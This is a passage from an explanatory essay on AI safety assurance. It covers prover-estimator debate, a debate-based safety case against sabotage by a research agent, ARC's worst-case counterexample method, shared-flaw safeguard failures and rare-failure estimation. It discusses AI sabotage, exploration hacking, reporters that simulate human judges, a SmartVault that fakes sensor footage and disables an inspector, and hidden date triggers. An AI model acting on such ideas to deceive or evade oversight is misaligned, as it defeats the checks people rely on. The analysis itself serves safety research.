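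The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists by correcting his probabilities whenever Alice could distinguish them from the truth. Each correction requires the true answers, so nobody can carry out this procedure, and ordinary training would have to find such a Bob another way. Bob must also know what Alice knows. Irving expects this to hold if they are copies of the same model, but not if Alice is a stronger model.

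The result also concerns averages, so Alice may win some debates with a wrong answer as long as dishonesty doesn't benefit her over the whole range of questions. A breaker in ARC's game could still describe a question on which the protocol rewards the wrong answer.

### Why the proof needs stability

Bob's reply to the obfuscated argument works just as well against an honest one. Suppose Alice gives a correct proof with 100 steps, all of which must be true. Bob says that the conclusion is false, that exactly one step is wrong, and that each step has a 99% chance of being right. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only one percentage point off on each step, so Alice can win very little from him by choosing a single step.

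Stability limits this tactic. An argument step is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. For the 100-step proof, ρ is 100 because one error is enough to overturn the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with the claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose eight of twelve studies find it effective. The majority is lost only if at least two of those eight are wrong. If each is wrong with probability at most ε, the expected number of wrong studies is at most 8ε, so the chance that two or more are wrong is at most 4ε. Here ρ is 4, although there are twelve subclaims.

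The difference grows with each level of the debate. If every claim rested on twelve subclaims and the debate had three levels, an opponent who chose subclaims at random would need about 12³, or 1,728, debates to find a single hidden flaw. Prover-estimator debate would need something like 4³, or 64, debates to give a useful training signal. But the upper limit that Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2 to the power of 3q, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. That factor is about 4,000 for four subclaims and about 69 billion for twelve. Bob may need less computation than this, but the proven guarantee is weakest for arguments with many parallel pieces of evidence, which tend to be the most stable.

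In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a revised version with three more authors. They report an error in the main theorem of the first preprint and correct it by redefining stability. They still call stability a primary limitation of their work and say they are trying to understand it.

If an argument is unstable, an honest Alice may receive too little reward for training to favour her, but a dishonest Alice gains nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that the protocol needs stability to be useful, not to be safe. However, safety does depend on the evidence being independent when debaters stabilise an argument by collecting several pieces of evidence for each claim and taking a majority vote. The protocol does not check this independence. If five studies used the same faulty data, for example, one mistake can overturn the whole vote.

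### The safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer might use debate to argue that an AI research agent is safe. The agent works inside an AI company, in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the data centre. The main danger the paper examines is sabotage, such as faked data or false conclusions.

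The case rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a limit, ε.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

Obfuscated arguments are a problem for claim 2. Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process, M, that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge consider them all. They argue that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true even after small disturbances. M would expose the flaw in an obfuscated argument because it examines every branch, but a debate may miss the flaw and give a different answer.

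Buhl and colleagues call this the "primary failure mode" for the claim that debate matches M. As a defeater, it could be written as "a debater can reliably win with an argument whose flaw neither side can find". It rebuts the claim that debate matches M, because that claim is false if the defeater is true of the chosen protocol. It undercuts the claim that the agent rarely gives wrong answers, but does not rebut it, since an agent might be honest for some reason unrelated to the rewards.

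The sketch calls for a proof that the protocol matches M, which would refute the defeater. When Buhl and colleagues wrote it in May 2025, prover-estimator debate was unpublished, and they were only optimistic that it would supply the proof. They also included a separate claim, the stability assumption, that small changes in the debaters' probabilities would not change M's answers, but they left the space for its evidence blank.

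The counterexample has thus narrowed to whether the arguments an agent needs for a particular use are stable, which engineers could investigate. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, the stability claim would be unsupported, and so would every claim that depends on it. Buhl and colleagues accept that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument from their sketch. They suggest that later work might remove the need for stability, for example by aiming for honest answers instead of correct ones.

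The proof would not deal with faults in M itself. A dishonest debater might define a word differently in two subclaims, and if each judge sees only one of them, even a complete search could miss the trick. Christiano and colleagues objected in the ELK report that the model may know things from experience that it cannot justify in steps people can follow, so debate might fail to bring out that knowledge even if it worked as intended.

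### Which errors the case can tolerate

Claim 4 allows for some errors because Buhl and colleagues choose a low-stakes setting, where a small number of decisions cannot do much damage before developers retrain the agent. They assume that effective sabotage takes at least Z bad actions in one run, and that every error is as harmful as a hostile agent could make it.

| Error | Tolerated? | Reason |
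|---|---|---|
| Fewer than Z bad actions in a run | Yes | They are too few for effective sabotage |
| Random mistakes by judges | Yes | They should average out during training |
| Large systematic mistakes by judges | No | Training would reward wrong answers |
| Bad actions coordinated across runs | No | Together they could reach Z |
| One action that causes severe harm | No | Retraining would come too late |
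| A reliable way to win with obfuscated arguments | No | Training would reinforce it, so ε might not stay small |

The safety case can therefore hold if an obfuscated argument occasionally wins by luck, but not if obfuscation is a winning strategy. Accepting a low error rate as a residual risk would not resolve the original defeater, which is a reason to doubt that the error rate is low.

Bad actions may also cluster in some runs, which the average error rate would not show. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. Runs then contain one bad action on average. If bad actions occurred independently, about one run in ten million would contain ten or more. But the average would be the same if every tenth run contained ten bad actions and the others contained none, and the agent could then sabotage a tenth of its runs.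 Buhl and colleagues propose to calculate the risk from probability distributions over the error rate, the number of actions and Z. The developers would also need evidence about how errors cluster within a run, since resetting the data centre only helps to separate one run from the next.

As a further check, the developers would hold several debates about each finished paper and use the paper only if it passed them all. This would help against chance errors, but much less against an obfuscated argument or a human bias that affected every debate.

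### Criticism and experiments

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarizes the first version. In the discussion of that summary, Barnes praised the technical work but said that it did not solve the examples she had given in 2020, and she did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had aimed to distinguish honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A protocol can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but it then also rejects honest arguments in which every step must be right.

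She was commenting on the original definition of stability. The revised theorem does cover such arguments, but with a high ρ, so the reward it guarantees an honest Alice may be too small to be useful in training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could support mathematical claims with machine-checked proofs and reserve debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

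In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used a version of the protocol to train language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models debated the answers to reading comprehension questions, and larger commercial models replaced the human judge. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed during training. In a sample debate after training, the subclaims drifted from the claims they were supposed to support.

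Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and how language models learn, not merely to the models' size. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they used small models and shallow debates, and trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities instead of to win the game. They also say they did not measure obfuscation. The experiment did not test whether sound arguments are stable, because the models did not reliably produce them. The experiment is more relevant to claim 1 of the safety case, since it gives a reason to doubt that training will reach the equilibrium described in the theorem.

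Other parts of the case are unfinished too. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain winning strategies so that training will not reinforce them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists this as an open problem for outside researchers, along with designing a protocol in which the estimator can block questions that exploit human biases.

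*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026) argues more generally that alignment safety cases rarely give enough attention to managing hazards throughout a system's life, which is one of the main purposes of a safety case in established industries. The debate sketch partly meets this criticism by including continued training during use. However, it works through only research sabotage in detail and leaves malicious code and the agent's escape from the data centre to similar arguments.

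Irving said in 2025 that experiments since the original work on obfuscation had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case, suggested a way to find out how often stable arguments exist. Debaters would see a textbook proof and argue about whether it uses a particular theorem, before a judge who could not see the proof. The researchers would know the right answer, but a dishonest debater could offer a different, valid proof of the same result. The honest debater would then have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau said he was unsure what independent evidence for such a judgement would look like.

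## When an unlikely objection should block acceptance

A safety engineer may leave an objection unresolved because the failure it describes is unlikely, but a builder in ARC's game may not. ARC's reasons for this strictness apply to some decisions about real systems but not to others.

### Why ARC insists on the worst case

Christiano and colleagues fear that a method that works for AI systems of roughly human ability will fail soon after systems pass that level, before anyone has time to develop another. For example, a method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could fail very quickly once they surpass people in important areas. Researchers might have little chance to study the problem, or to get a clear warning of it, until the danger was very close. They would have less time if AI improved faster.

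If this is right, a failure rate from today's systems is the wrong figure for an assurance case about future systems. Aviation regulators can expose people to a new aircraft gradually because early failures are usually visible and survivable, but a sudden breakdown of the kind ARC fears might be neither.

The worst case may also be easier to work on. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) argues that it is often easier to think of one story in which an algorithm fails than to find out how it behaves in practice. Researchers can reason about simple or extreme cases without knowing what future AI will look like. He wants to avoid "egregious misalignment", in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. He guessed a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which nobody could tell a plausible story of this happening. If the search failed, he expected it to turn up simple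 situations in which misalignment seemed inevitable, which would also be worth knowing.

This work can be quick. Christiano once objected to imitative generalisation, in which people search for a better model of the world, by describing an AI that simulates the world atom by atom. The scenario was contradictory because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. He then imagined an AI whose model is less detailed but still unfamiliar to people, and the objection worked again. An engineer would say that he had refuted one defeater and found a more credible one, and he did both without an experiment.

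Christiano would not deploy a system just because it survived such objections. When Wei Dai asked in a comment what else he would do, Christiano listed attacks by a hostile test team, training runs under the worst conditions the safety argument allows, tests of each key claim, and studies of how the results change as models grow. He expected this practical work to outweigh the theory by orders of magnitude. He also thought there might be a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming, so he wanted researchers to do practical and theoretical work at the same time.

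### Reasons to study a case and reasons to expect it

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris (2021) says that people confuse several reasons for assuming the worst. Mary Phuong, who discussed the essay with him, suggested sorting these reasons by asking when people should believe that things will go badly and when they should merely concentrate on the cases where they do.

Cryptographers often design for a bad case even when they think it is unlikely. When they invented public-key cryptography, they assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message. They knew this is usually untrue, but a method that keeps messages private from such an eavesdropper also works when nobody is listening.

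Shlegeris also describes a reason based on where a researcher can help most. If the chance of disaster falls along an S-shaped logistic curve as researchers make progress, the curve is steepest in the middle, so a little progress reduces the risk about 25 times as much when the risk is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%. Someone who thinks disaster fairly unlikely should therefore prepare for a worse world than they expect. A commenter on the essay objected that the choice also depends on what everybody else is working on, and that the 90% worlds may be the better choice if nobody is working on them.

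Neither reason justifies rejecting a system. The cryptographer's eavesdropper and the researcher's worse-than-expected world are worth studying even if they are improbable. To block acceptance, a reviewer needs a reason to think that the failure will happen, or that its probability is too high given the harm it would do.

### Objections to worst-case review

Real neural networks are unlikely to simulate physics or draw logical deductions from a tidy list of axioms, so one complaint is that the breaker wastes researchers' time on models nobody will build. Christiano defends examples with such models much as he and his colleagues defend the tidy Bayes net, and adds that he knows of no alignment technique that depends on the model being messy. But he rules out stories in which the model is too weak to matter.

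A more damaging complaint is that the standard may be impossible to meet. One commenter on Shlegeris's essay expected most worst-case assumptions to make the problem unsolvable, and was more hopeful that lessons from experiments would carry over to much more advanced AI. The commenter cited a project at Redwood, an AI safety organisation, to make language models robust against an adversary who chooses the input. The commenter thought existing techniques could not achieve this even against a fairly restricted adversary, but that researchers would still learn something from trying.

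The same commenter pointed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method makes good predictions in every conceivable world. Another reader replied that a method can still have low regret, meaning it does nearly as well as the best alternative it is compared with. A weather forecaster who combines the advice of ten experts cannot be right when all ten are usually wrong, but can do nearly as well as the best of them. ELK is a similarly modest goal, because the reporter has to say only what the predictor knows, however little that is.

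Worst-case review also rejects useful methods. Christiano rejects training on human feedback because an AI could gain control of the cameras and show people a convincing fiction. He thinks this will likely happen eventually, but that it is "far from certain" and might take a long time. A developer who gave up human feedback today for that reason would lose a useful method. But ARC's rule only bars researchers from calling it a solution. Christiano and colleagues think people should still install many independent sensors, and that some of the simplest approaches to ELK would already be useful in practice. The rule doesn't settle how far a developer should rely on any of them.

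One of Shlegeris's readers suggested a standard between the worst case and the average, borrowed from engineers who run large online services. These engineers measure, for example, how long the slowest 1% of requests take, and ignore the single slowest. A similar standard for alignment would give credit to a partial method that handles 99% of cases, but it would be a poor standard if an AI were looking for the other 1%.

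The breaker also has to decide when to stop. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, told Christiano that he could object to any method because its designers will always have overlooked some circumstance, training may have taught the model a habit that fails there, and the circumstance may then arise. Christiano replied that he starts from stories like this but tries to fill in the details by asking what about the habit and the circumstance leads to disaster. Without those details, Shah's story resembles Viger's example of a useless defeater, which is that the case may have overlooked something somewhere.

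Christiano treats a story as plausible until somebody shows otherwise. He adds details a limited number of times and then judges whether it still holds together. He and Shah agreed that this takes discretion. Once a story passes, though, it counts as much as any other. A story that needs a bizarre predictor defeats a proposal just as one that needs an ordinary predictor does, so the method doesn't help a developer who can fix only one problem decide which to fix. ARC's judges compared counterexamples in the 2022 contest, but only to award prize money.

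Christiano does let the builder add an explicit assumption about the world and discard the stories that violate it. A commenter on his essay asked whether the builder could assume that a certain failure is very improbable, such as an AI's model wrongly predicting that disabling its own safety interlocks would leave the AI unchanged and bring excellent results. The commenter proposed reducing such risks to "residual levels" and supporting the assumption with simulations and experiments. An engineer would call this accepting a residual risk. If builders could make such assumptions freely, their game would become much more like assurance review.

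### When something searches for the failure

Suppose that only one plan in a million would fool the SmartVault's sensors. An owner who picked a plan at random could reasonably ignore the danger. But the SmartVault's planner, the part that looks for good actions, considers a great many plans before it chooses. If the plans are independent, the chance that at least one of n plans would fool the sensors is

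1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

| Plans searched | Chance of meeting at least one that fools the sensors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | about 10% |
| 1 million | about 63% |
| 10 million | about 99.995% |

If one plan in a million is bad, a search of ten million plans will include ten bad ones on average. If a bad plan scores best, the planner will choose it. One reason to expect this, which Christiano gives, is that a fictional video can look much better than any future the AI could really bring about. If the bad plans only tied for best with a million honest ones, and the planner chose among them at random, it would pick a bad one about once in 100,000 searches.

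The probability also depends on whether the plans are independent. Ten million plans might be small variations on 1,000 basic ideas, where the variations on each idea either all fool the sensors or all fail to. The planner would then have only 1,000 independent chances, and the probability would be about 0.1%. An engineer who relied on this would need evidence that the variations succeed or fail together.

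Shlegeris describes ten intelligent people checking an unaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden problems. He expects the AI to find a harmful action that they miss. Like the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he rejects the argument that things will probably be fine because only a small share of possible actions would be disastrous. In such cases, a reviewer should not dismiss an objection merely because the harmful action is rare. To dismiss it, the reviewer would need evidence that no such action exists, or that the AI could not find one or would have no reason to choose one.

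### When the doubt is about the model

Now suppose the owner adds a reporter and has good grounds for 99% confidence that it is a direct translator. There is a 1% chance that it is a human simulator. This doubt concerns how training turned out, and it does not grow when the planner searches more plans. If an honest reporter exposes every bad plan and a human simulator exposes none, the chance that the planner meets a bad plan and the reporter misses it is

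0.01 × 0.99995 ≈ 0.01

The owner's risk is therefore about 1%, whether the planner searches ten million plans or ten billion. Shlegeris makes the same distinction. Gradient descent does not search for harmful models, so the risk depends on how common bad models are among those it might find, not on whether any exist. If half of those models were safe, people would have a 50% chance of getting a safe one.

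A reviewer can weigh a doubt like this against the possible harm, as Assurance 2.0 requires. A 1% doubt might be tolerable if the reporter were protecting a diamond, but it would probably be far too high if the reporter guarded against something that could kill thousands of people. Copying the reporter would not spread the risk, because the copies would all be honest or all be human simulators. One bad training run could therefore affect every owner at once.

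The 1% figure also needs a source. One reader of *My research methodology* pointed out that most physically possible bridges would fall down, yet people could reliably win money by betting that newly finished bridges will stand. Another replied that this depends on somebody knowing how to design a bridge that stands, and that nobody can yet do the equivalent for AI. Bridge builders can estimate failure rates from a long record, but for a new way of training reporters, 1% might be only a guess.

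Even a sound estimate can become too low if the developers select among models. Suppose they train 100 reporters, each with an independent 1% chance of being a human simulator. The chance that at least one is a human simulator is about 63%. If the developers choose a reporter at random, the risk stays at 1%. But some of the training labels may be wrong in ways that a human simulator would reproduce. If the developers then keep the reporter that matches the most labels, they will tend to choose a human simulator whenever they have one, and the risk could rise to about 63%.

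A reviewer should therefore find out what is being selected and how candidates are scored. Plans, models and training methods can all be selected by score, and a failure that raises a candidate's score is much more likely to appear in the finished system than in a randomly chosen candidate.

### Adding up the doubts

Some unlikely failures deserve attention only because there are so many of them. Shlegeris thinks it unlikely that a terrorist will join an AI's data labelers and poison its training data. But he suspects there are a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each had a 0.1% chance, the chance that at least one would happen could be as high as 10%.

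Bloomfield and colleagues use the same arithmetic in their sum-of-doubts rule. They define doubt as 1 minus confidence, so 99.5% confidence leaves a doubt of 0.5%. By default, the doubt in a parent claim is the sum of the doubts in its subclaims and its side-claim. A claim that rests on twelve others, each with a doubt of 0.5%, has a doubt of at most

12 × 0.5% = 6%

This limit holds however the doubts are related. If the twelve claims together guarantee the parent claim, the parent claim can be false only if at least one of the twelve is false. The chance that at least one is false is highest, at 6%, if no two are ever false together. It is about 5.8% if they are independent, and 0.5% if all twelve are always true or false together.

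The calculated limit is too low if the engineers leave out a doubt. Suppose nobody has written down a thirteenth doubt, of 10%. The limit should be 16%, but the engineers still calculate 6%. If they then halve each of the twelve doubts they know about, their figure drops to 3%, but the correct limit drops only to 13% because they haven't reduced the largest doubt.

One remedy is to include a doubt about whether the list is complete. If the engineers are 95% confident that it is, they add 5% and get 11%. But they would have to justify the 95%, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that a hazard analysis "can never be declared perfect". The sum might also omit the probability of an accepted residual risk unless the engineers deliberately keep it, because the risk counts as false when the software checks the argument.

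Strictly speaking, Bloomfield and colleagues apply the rule only to closed cases, but their software also calculates rough figures for open ones to help engineers see where to work next. They use the total to balance effort across a case and to decide where cheaper evidence is enough for a less dangerous application, not to approve a system. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the rule for general use, but it remains valid as an upper limit.

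Worst-case review cannot guard against an objection that nobody raises either. Wei Dai asked Christiano why the comparison with cryptography did not make him more pessimistic about alignment. Christiano answered that for almost any practical system with a security proof, he would expect to easily find attacks that the proof does not cover. He thought theorists usually knew about such attacks but that developers gave them low priority. A breaker in ARC's game may be just as thorough as those theorists and still miss a counterexample, so a proposal that survives the game may still have one.

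### Safeguards that fail together

Engineers often answer an unlikely objection by adding a second safeguard. If each safeguard fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. But if the same flaw causes every failure of both, they fail together one time in 100, so the second safeguard adds no protection.

Even a partly shared cause of failure can make safeguards much more likely to fail together. Suppose that two safeguards each fail 1% of the time, and that a tenth of each one's failures come from a common flaw while the rest are independent. The common flaw defeats both safeguards once in 1,000 times. Including coincidental failures raises the rate to about once in 925. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would still leave the risk at about one in 1,000, although the engineers might have multiplied the three 1% failure rates and claimed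 a risk of one in a million.

Engineers might argue in an assurance case that two safeguards, each of which fails 1% of the time, will fail together only once in 10,000 times. They get that figure by multiplying the two probabilities, which assumes that the failures are independent. The objection that one flaw may defeat both safeguards would undercut that step, however good the evidence for each 1% figure. Until somebody refutes the objection, the engineers can claim only that both safeguards fail together no more than once in 100 times. If the harm is serious, an objection about a shared flaw should block acceptance even when each safeguard has a good record.

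Christiano and colleagues discuss a version of this problem in their SmartVault example. The owner might install many cameras that watch one another, so that tampering with all of them at once is hard. They doubt this would stop every plan, and they think it is dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it. The owner might also send a person to inspect the vault, but in the worst case they imagine, the SmartVault incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself.

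Even independent sensors give less protection when a planner searches many plans. Suppose one plan in 1,000 fools each of two sensors, independently. One plan in a million then fools both, and a planner that searches ten million plans will almost certainly find one. A third such sensor reduces the proportion to one in a billion and the planner's chance to about 1%. But if the planner searched 1,000 times as many plans, its chance would rise to 99.995%, the same as with two sensors and the original search. If all three sensors send their pictures through the same recorder, the planner only has to find a way to corrupt the recorder.

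Reporters can also share weaknesses. Two reporters trained on the same people's labels might both be human simulators and miss the same theft. Their agreement would then be little better evidence than one reporter's answer. The owner would have more reason to trust a second safeguard that did not depend on what those people believe, such as a lock the AI cannot operate.

### ARC's work on estimating rare failures

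After the ELK report, ARC looked for a principled way to make estimates without a proof, using what it calls heuristic arguments. These start from the presumption of independence, which means assuming that things are unrelated until someone finds a connection, then revising the estimate to account for it.

Prime numbers give a simple example. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. With no other information, we can estimate how often a number and the number two above it are both prime by multiplying the two chances, which gives about one in 191. But if the first number is odd, so is the second, and almost all primes are odd, which doubles the estimate to about one in 95. One of any three consecutive odd numbers is divisible by 3, which lowers the estimate to about one in 127. Further considerations of the same sort bring it to about one in 145, close to what people find when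 they count, although nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs.

A new consideration acts as an undercutting defeater here because it removes the grounds for multiplying. In Assurance 2.0 it would leave the claim unsupported, whereas in a heuristic argument it raises or lowers the estimate, so the person using the estimate knows how much the objection matters. But the estimate can still be badly wrong if nobody has noticed an important connection.

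ARC has tried to apply this thinking to neural networks. Hilton (2025) defines the problem in *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's research. Given a model, a range of inputs and a description of a catastrophe, the task is to estimate how likely the catastrophe is when it is too rare to find by running the model on random inputs. If a team can run the model a billion times and the failure occurs once in ten billion runs, the team has less than a 10% chance of seeing it.

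Such tiny probabilities matter because they can rise sharply when the inputs change. Hilton imagines a model that behaves well until it believes that the year is 2032. Testers could give it newspaper articles with false dates, but an intelligent model might notice that the details do not fit. They could instead randomise details such as the president's name and hope that some rare combination would convince it. If they examined the inside of the model, they might find three neurons that each check one detail. They could then work out that the model would misbehave if all three fired together, without having to find an article that made this happen.

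Suppose each of the three neurons fires once in 10,000 inputs. Under the presumption of independence, the probability that all three fire together is one in a trillion, so this would almost certainly not happen in a billion test runs. Then somebody notices that all three respond to genuine articles from 2032. The estimate for today's inputs might stay tiny, but the estimate for 2032 would be close to 1. A reviewer who had accepted the first estimate for permanent use would have to withdraw that acceptance.

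Hilton and his colleagues tested several methods on language models with one, two or four layers, all very small by current standards. They fed the models random sequences of tokens (pieces of text) and called it a "catastrophe" if a model's top choice for the next token was a particular one, such as "tree". They picked tokens for which the probability of this was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use about as much computing as 100,000 runs of the model, and the researchers used a billion runs to work out the true probabilities.

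Their best method for using the model's internals split each result into two parts and recombined the parts from different runs. Assuming the two parts were independent, it could in effect examine ten billion combinations from 100,000 runs. It did better than random sampling, but importance sampling did better still. Importance sampling favors inputs that are more likely to cause the event, then corrects for that choice. It treats the model largely as a black box, although it uses gradients to choose the inputs.

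Hilton still expects methods that look inside the model to outperform black-box search eventually. A model could hide its trigger behind a calculation that is easy to perform but very hard to reverse, as in cryptography, and black-box search might never find an input that activates it. After the experiments, ARC returned to even simpler neural networks to develop the theory. As of October 2025 it had early theoretical results, but its experiments did not give reviewers a way to reliably estimate the probability of a rare failure in a large model.
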